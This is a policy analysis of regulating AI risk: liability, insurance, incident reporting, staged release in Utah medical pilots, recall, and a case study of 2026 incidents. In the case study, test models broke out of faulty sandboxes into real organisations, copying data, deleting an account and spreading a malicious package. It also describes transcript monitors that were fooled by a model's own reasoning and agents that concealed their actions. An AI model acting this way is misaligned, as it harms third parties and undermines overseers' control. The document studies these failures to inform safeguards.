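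Anthropic has loosened some of its control over METR. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that, from October, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic couldn't veto publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic could still redact it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though not its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means that as METR's access improved, readers had to trust more of its analysis without seeing the evidence.

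In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how good the evaluators are. Rival companies could also learn which safety methods work.

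Her proposal fits a management requirement quite well. A law could require developers to publish, for instance, how often their monitoring caught deliberately planted sabotage, with enough detail for others to repeat the test. Developers would object, sometimes rightly, that some of this was confidential. An independent body could settle those disputes, so that developers wouldn't decide alone which evidence about their own risks the public may see.

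## What can rules do about harm that appears only after release?

A developer can pass every audit and still release a model that later causes harm. Whether a rule that applies after release can limit the damage depends largely on why the harm came late.

Some harm appears only after release because a failure too rare to show up in testing can still happen every day in a service with millions of users. A duty to monitor and correct works well if each failure is a wrong refund, since the company can notice the complaints, fix the fault and repay its customers. It is not enough if a single failure could kill thousands of people, because the correction would come after the deaths.

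New tools and modifications are easier to regulate because somebody decides to make the change. For example, a law can require a fresh assessment when a company connects its payment system to a chatbot that previously only answered questions. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system will have to suspend it if they have reason to think it may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues describe this duty as absolute, whereas most of the Act's other duties on users require only care. Neither rule would do much about someone who modifies a downloaded model at home.

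Harm can also come from many systems acting at once. Reed and colleagues warn that financial firms' AI agents may converge on the same strategy without any agreement between the firms, because the agents run on similar models and overlapping data. Suppose 50 firms each use an agent that sells when prices fall by 3 percent. Each sale would be a sensible precaution on its own, but together the sales could turn a small fall into a crash. A regulator that checked each firm's conduct afterwards would find no obvious fault, so it would have to watch the whole market. A UK parliamentary committee has recommended that AI in finance be stress-tested by the end of 2026. Such tests could expose some of these interactions before a crash.

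Slow social effects are even harder to regulate. Kolt, a legal scholar, gives the example of systems that talk to millions of people and subtly change their values or influence elections. There may be no single incident to report and no victim who can prove a loss. Regulators could give researchers access to usage data so they can look for changes over several years, but by then the changes may be difficult to reverse. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation may also move harm somewhere less visible, though the paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens.

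A model with a concealed aim might behave well until it has a good opportunity to pursue that aim. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* contrasts a system that reveals its misalignment early, when people can still reprogram it or shut it down, with one that waits until it can escape human control. Rules that act after release could help a great deal in the first case. In the second, monitoring might catch the model's preparations, but a penalty would probably come too late.

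### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Liability is a general outcome duty that requires whoever causes harm to pay for it. It can cover harms that nobody predicted, which is a real advantage over a list of prescribed tests. The economist Steven Shavell compared it with safety regulation in a classic analysis. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations, which apply to AI roughly as follows:

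- **Knowledge.** Liability is attractive when firms understand their risks better than regulators do. AI developers usually have this advantage, although they may not understand their models well either.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns.
- **Escape from suit.** It is also weaker when victims may be unable to work out who harmed them, or to prove it.
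- **Administrative cost.** Courts need to act only when someone brings a case, whereas regulators must also inspect firms that never cause harm.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm:

expected harm = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

expected payment = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

The firm can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it only a tenth of the right incentive. A $200 million safeguard that halved the risk would spare society $500 million in expected harm but save the firm only $50 million in expected payments, so a firm that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. Shavell (2005) adds that people who can't pay for the harm they might do will also take up dangerous activities too often. In this example, the firm would release the model for an expected profit of $150 million, although the expected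 harm is almost seven times as large.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that a firm's inability to pay matters less under negligence. If a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove the firm's whole expected payment of $100 million rather than half of it. The firm would then spend up to $100 million on the safeguard, which is better but still not enough.

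A negligence rule also requires a court to decide what reasonable care was. Developers might not be able to defend themselves by showing that their rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. The paper argues that voluntary AI safety standards could acquire legal force, since a court could use them to judge what a reasonable developer would have done.

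Liability weakens further when victims can't trace a harmful act to one company in the supply chain. If victims had a one-in-five chance of proving their case, the firm's expected payment under strict liability would fall from $100 million to $20 million, which is a fiftieth of the expected harm.

Some harm is also irreversible. Money can replace a damaged building but not a dead person, and after human extinction no court would exist to order payment. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts much of this objection, writing in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

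### Insurance and penalties for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, maintains that liability should be central because it deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments pass proper regulation. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, lists the main parts of his proposal as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages.

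In theory, compulsory insurance could restore the missing incentive. If the firm in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $1 billion for it. Halving the risk would then cut the premium by about $500 million, so the $200 million safeguard would pay for itself. But the insurer would have to know that the safeguard halves the risk, and it has no record of AI catastrophes to work this out from. The insurer would also need to be able to pay $100 billion.

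Kierans and colleagues explain that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certification. The offer might persuade developers to document their safety work, but under a cap, a firm could still cause more harm than it would have to pay for.

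Weil's other remedy is to punish near misses, which are smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $100 billion disaster also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident. Ordinary liability leaves out $900 million of the disaster's expected harm. A court could close that gap by adding $9 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, since a 10 percent chance of paying $9 billion is an expected penalty of $900 million. The firm could just about pay those damages. But if the smaller accident were only 5 percent likely, the punitive damages would have to be $18 billion, which is more than the firm owns.

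The remedy therefore depends on fairly frequent warnings before catastrophes. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. A model that waits for its best opportunity to cause harm would pose that kind of risk.

Firms might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that warn of a disaster without preventing the disaster itself. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this potential problem. He would therefore base punitive damages largely on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right quantity to estimate, but a court would struggle to do so, and a developer's lawyers would certainly dispute the result.

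The case for making liability central is thus much stronger for AI fraud or bad medical advice than for catastrophes. Firms can pay for most of the harm from fraud and bad advice, and enough cases occur for insurers to price the risk. For extreme risks, liability must be combined with rules that apply before release. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and firms can escape paying.

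### Reporting incidents

Courts and regulators can respond to a near miss only if they hear about it, so many frontier AI laws require developers to report serious incidents. According to CSIS, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, while California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set deadlines that vary with severity. California usually allows 15 days after discovery, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

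A short deadline gives the authorities a chance to warn other companies, but the developer may not yet know what went wrong. UK AISI's test agents attacked outsiders in July 2026, for instance, and Anthropic published its assessment of the incident in October. A sensible law would require a brief early warning and a fuller explanation later. Varying the deadline by severity also makes sense if the developer can judge severity early, but a stolen password and the start of a major cyberattack may look much the same on the first day.

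The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. California's duty to report a deceptive model, for example, applies only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer could decide that an odd but harmless episode doesn't meet that threshold, while a regulator who had received similar reports from four other companies might recognise a pattern. Lower thresholds would reveal more of these patterns but also produce many reports that turn out to be unimportant.

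Even a complete report may not help predict the next failure. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions vary so much that one breach says little about whether the same agent, or a similar one, will commit another. Reports would be more useful if developers had to keep the logs and the exact version of the model, so that investigators could replay the incident many times. Slow social effects would still go unreported, because no one could say when the incident happened.

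### When ignorance pays

Firms can report only what they find, and monitoring can produce evidence against them. According to Reed and colleagues, firms will prefer not to know when a warning arrives too late to prevent the harm but early enough to prove that they knew about it.

Suppose two banks use the same faulty agent to approve loans. One reviews the agent's decisions weekly and discovers on Friday that it has been rejecting qualified applicants, while the other hardly checks. By Monday, each bank has rejected another 200 qualified applicants, but only the careful bank has a record showing that it already knew about the fault. If liability depends on that knowledge, the careless bank may be better off.

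Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that documentation can protect responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. The two positions are compatible, because records help a firm that acts on the problems it finds but hurt one that does nothing about them. But a firm has to choose its monitoring before it knows what it will find or how much a fix will cost, so some firms may prefer not to look. Kierans and colleagues also cite a finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

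The law can weaken a firm's incentive to stay ignorant of faults in its system. It could require a minimum level of monitoring and hold firms responsible for what that monitoring would have revealed. Strict liability would also help, because a firm would pay whether or not it knew about the fault, although its records might still help victims prove the cause. Regulators could also set lighter penalties for firms that promptly report and correct a problem, but should not extend this leniency to firms that repeatedly report the same fault without fixing it.

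### Utah's acne prescriptions

Staged release gives a system more freedom as experience with it accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions, and the system then recommends a treatment. Patients have weekly check-ins, and the company reports to the state monthly.

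ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. If doctors reliably recognised every serious error and found none, the rule of three would give these limits:

| Stage | What doctors do | Highest serious-error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | 0.6% |
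| Rest of the pilot | Review a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Accounts differ slightly on where the middle stage ends. KSL reports that it covers approximately the next 500 patients, while Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, says it covers the first 500 prescriptions. The difference has little effect on what the reviews can show.

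The scheme should detect common mistakes quickly. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in earlier real cases. If the true figure is 96 percent, doctors would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions and could stop any of those four that were dangerous. In the middle stage, they would find a mistake only after the patient had received the prescription, though perhaps before it did much harm.

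Weekly sampling works well for sudden, widespread faults. Suppose the system later writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and doctors check 50. If an update made 10 percent of prescriptions wrong, the first sample would probably contain about five errors. But if one in 1,000 was dangerous, each weekly sample would have only a 5 percent chance of including one. On average, doctors would take 20 weeks to find a dangerous prescription, and about 20 patients would have received one by then.

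Doctors can also miss an error because they have the same incomplete information as the AI. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) notes that the system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. A doctor reading the records afterwards can't measure it either. Reviewing acne prescriptions won't reveal a suspicious mole on a patient's back that a dermatologist might have noticed during a visit.

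Some effects do not appear in individual cases. If the approved treatments include antibiotics, easier access could help resistant bacteria spread even if every prescription was reasonable. The pilot's reviews would probably not detect this within a year.

The acne system's narrow scope probably protects patients more than the reviews do. It can choose only from approved treatments, can't prescribe pills and doesn't treat severe acne. These design requirements limit the damage from undetected mistakes. A general-purpose agent with access to email and bank accounts has no comparable limit, so 100 supervised tasks would be a much weaker reason to stop supervising it. An agent with a concealed aim might also behave well until the supervision ended.

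A staged release can also require the system to perform well before it moves to the next stage. In another Utah pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with over 98 percent of 250 AI decisions before the AI can act alone, and then with over 99 percent of 1,000 more before monthly sampling begins. Reaching the 100th or 500th patient would show only how much the system had been used.

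Critics doubt that Utah should run such experiments at all. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objected that human review in such schemes becomes "episodic rather than continuous". According to Hooper Lundy, reviewers had rated the reported incidents as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. That rating is reassuring about the errors doctors caught, but it is little evidence about the risk from errors they couldn't see.

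### Recalling a model

Staged release is much safer if the developer can stop it. Customers of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never hold a copy of the weights, so the developer can correct the model, add a filter, restrict who uses it or switch it off for everyone within hours. Governments can use the same control. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive blocking non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

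Regulators may still hesitate to recall a model that a hospital relies on, because the hospital may need time to replace it. Switching off the model also can't undo a payment or retrieve dangerous instructions that a user has already saved. If someone has stolen the weights, or an agent has copied them to another computer, shutting down the developer's servers won't stop the copy.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and run it without contacting the developer again. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further, then share the result. A government could order websites to take down the file and forbid businesses to use it, which would reduce ordinary use and slow its spread. But the government couldn't delete copies on private computers, and people who intend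 to misuse the model are the least likely to obey.

None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains the full-shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047. Lawmakers could feasibly restore it for hosted models. But a duty covering every copy of a published model would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because no developer could comply.

A law could instead require developers to host a powerful new model for several months before publishing its weights. During that time, users would reveal common failures and unexpected abilities while the developer could still withdraw the model. But the hosted period wouldn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers would have to remove them and test the model before the developer published the weights.

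## How would each kind of rule have handled a real failure?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The known damage was fairly small, but the company published enough detail to compare how different rules would have worked. Most of the facts come from Anthropic, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

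### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could search. But a misconfiguration had left a route to the real internet open. An outside company, Irregular, had built all four test environments, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. As is usual in such tests, the filters that block hacking by released models were off.

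| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company's system, copied user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Entered one organisation's system and downloaded files | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
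| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | Machines belonging to the exercise |

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents within a day. The first two victims it contacted had noticed nothing. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

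In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its mind and described the models as reckless and biased in their reasoning towards continuing the task. Its evidence of bias came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from that model's run, one at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly reached that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic found no concealment and no aim beyond the assigned task. It considers the incidents serious, but not a new kind of misalignment.

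### Five rules for the same hazard

The rules below and the verdicts on them are this report's own analysis, not findings by Anthropic or anyone else. Each rule is simplified to show how its type works, and a real statute would need more detail.

1. Liability for intrusion: if a developer's model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, the developer must pay for the harm, however careful it was.
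2. Maximum intrusion rate: before releasing a model, a developer must show that the model enters forbidden systems in at most one in 1,000 runs of an official simulated test.
3. Verified isolation: before each test of a model without its usual safeguards, whoever runs the test must confirm that no machine or account within the model's reach offers a route to the internet.
4. Internal check: during such a test, the developer must examine the model's activations for signs that it believes its surroundings are real, and stop the run if it finds them.
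5. Documented risk plan: a developer must identify the risks of its work, including tests by contractors, write down how it will control them, and follow the plan.

| Rule | Applied before the event? | Prevented it? | Revealed it? | Reduced repetition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for intrusion | In force, but courts act only afterwards | Probably not | No | Partly |
| Maximum intrusion rate | No, because the intrusions came before release | No | No | Partly, with the right test |
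| Verified isolation | Yes | Probably, in all four cases | The open route, but not earlier intrusions | Yes, for this fault |
| Internal check | Yes, during each run | Possibly, in some cases | Possibly | Slightly |
| Documented risk plan | Yes | Probably not | Only if it required a search of old transcripts | Yes |

### Why isolation does best

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But the wording of the isolation rule matters. The model's own test environment had direct internet access only in the Opus 4.7 case. In the other three, the route ran through other machines or through credentials that the model found during the exercise, so an engineer who checked only the machine where the model started could have approved all three environments.

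The rule also has to apply to the right company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one vendor built every environment. Developers might rely on a vendor's assurance, as Anthropic did, if the duty fell only on them, but a duty only on vendors would miss the tests that developers run themselves. The draft applies to whoever runs the test, and a fuller version could also forbid developers to supply an unprotected model until they had seen the check's result. Anthropic now asks outside testers of such models to verify isolation before every evaluation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

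A rule requiring isolation would not have stopped OpenAI's models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that their environment could reach the internet only through one internal service, and that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service. An inspector who checked the configuration beforehand would probably have found nothing wrong. UK AISI's July test would have needed an exemption from the rule, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access.

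A law could require testers to give every agent a working way to stop. This much simpler design rule might have prevented two of Anthropic's incidents. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, so neither could finish its task. Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to stop, the model stopped within four turns every time.

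Telling a model to stay within bounds is less reliable. Anthropic replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with a reminder that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

### Why the pass mark depends on the test

The maximum intrusion rate would have applied too late, because all four incidents happened during tests that Anthropic runs before release. Legislators could apply the rule earlier, before anyone used a model without safeguards. But the official test would itself use the model without safeguards, so it would need an isolated environment.

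The result would then depend on which situations the test included. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, and the best of eight models did so in 12 percent. Some of these actions were deceptions rather than intrusions, and the software running the exercise was meant to provoke misconduct, but it still seems unlikely that any of the eight would meet a limit of one in 1,000. In another simulation, based on the attack on Hugging Face, the rate was zero for all eight.

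Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. An official test written in 2025 would probably not have included one either, and the models would have looked safe on ordinary exercises. Six of the first 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed involved an intrusion, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 percent chance of including one. Intrusions must have been more common in runs where the internet was reachable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those there were.

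A pass mark might still have changed an important decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the version without the exercises because staff found it more usable, although it scored slightly worse on alignment. Anthropic now calls dropping the exercises a mistake. A legal limit on intrusions would have given it a reason to keep them, but only if the official test could detect a difference between the two versions. In Anthropic's own tests at the time, the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

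### What the internal check would have added

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real website with real users, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped the run without anyone reading the activations. The model's main error was about whether it had permission to access the site. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent. A rule that covers only whether a model thinks its surroundings are real would therefore lead developers to check the wrong thing.

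The check looks more useful for Mythos 5. Its reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those the translated activations indicated that something was real. A rule that stopped a run after a single such signal might have ended this one early. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the same tool gives that signal in a genuine simulation, so we don't know how many harmless tests the rule would also have stopped. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive on its own. It found no comparable hidden doubts in the research model's reasoning.

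### A plan that missed the hazard

Anthropic had already published risk reports and a safety framework when it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security in April 2026. It later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. A test network of fictional companies had seemed fairly safe because nothing in it was real. A law requiring a written plan would probably have produced much the same plan, with the same gap, unless it specifically mentioned tests by contractors, as the draft above does with the benefit of hindsight.

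The planning rule is better at preventing a second failure, because a known hazard is easy to add to a plan. Anthropic now requires testers to state what is out of bounds, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the model continuously. No such rule forced it to make these changes, so the law would make the most difference at a company less willing to act.

### Why liability reveals so little

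Existing American hacking law doesn't provide the strict liability in the first rule. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that federal prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no employee told these models to attack outsiders. Civil suits would probably depend on whether the company failed to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Each new incident makes that failure easier to argue. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, says that only the first company could claim not to have known what its models might do. Liability should therefore deter repeat intrusions more than it deterred the first. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking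 law to operators of AI agents.

Strict liability would remove the argument about foreseeability, but a victim can't sue over an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The damages might also have been too small to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies that install new software in isolated environments to check it.

A search of old transcripts revealed the intrusions, and none of the five rules clearly requires such a search. A duty to report incidents might not cover such intrusions either. KQED reports that California's law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, because the duty covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A sixth rule could require developers to search their test records for intrusions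 and notify the victims.

### Two harder versions of the case

In the first variation, a model copies a company's passwords during a test and nobody notices. The developer releases the model, and six months later criminals get the passwords and use them to steal from the company's customers. In the second, the model deletes its traces and writes innocent-looking reasoning while it attacks.

| Rule | What changes if the damage surfaces months after release | What changes if the model conceals its conduct |
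|---|---|---|
| Liability for intrusion | May now reveal the intrusion, because the victim has a reason to investigate | Does less to reduce repetition, because victims lack proof |
| Maximum intrusion rate | Reduces repetition only after the public has used the model for months | May not reduce repetition at all, if the model also behaves well in the official test |
| Verified isolation | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model can break out |
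| Internal check | Can reveal the intrusion later only if the developer kept the transcript and the model | Becomes more valuable, but no more accurate |
| Documented risk plan | Can reveal the intrusion only if the developer kept its records | Less likely to reveal the intrusion, if monitors trust the model's reasoning |

The January incident resembles the first variation, since about seven months passed before Anthropic found it. The company could investigate only because it still had the transcripts. Liability has one added advantage in this version, because robbed customers complain and someone looks for the cause. But the victim would have to trace its loss to a test it had never heard of, so the rule would work much better alongside a duty to keep test records.

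The delay does not affect isolation, because isolation prevents the theft. Isolation would not work if the intrusion happened after release, while a customer was using the model, because many customers need agents with internet access. The equivalent design rule would then require filters on the released model. Anthropic found that the filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on.

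An agent could realistically also conceal such a failure, although Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents tried to hide what they had done.

The Mythos 5 incident suggests that some monitoring would work badly. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run, and it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the prompts, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. A risk plan would therefore need network traffic records that the model can't alter and at least one monitor that ignores what the model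 writes about itself.

Concealment increases the value of the internal check the most, because the model's own account is no longer usable. There is slight evidence that Mythos 5's answers depended on who would read them. It acknowledged possible real harm 13 percent of the time under ordinary questioning, and 27 percent when it was promised that its answer would stay private. Activations might reveal such a difference without any questioning. But the tools for reading them would be no more reliable than before, and a model trained to evade them could defeat this rule too. Isolation doesn't depend on what the model says or thinks, so it would still work against a dishonest model that couldn't find a flaw in the barrier.
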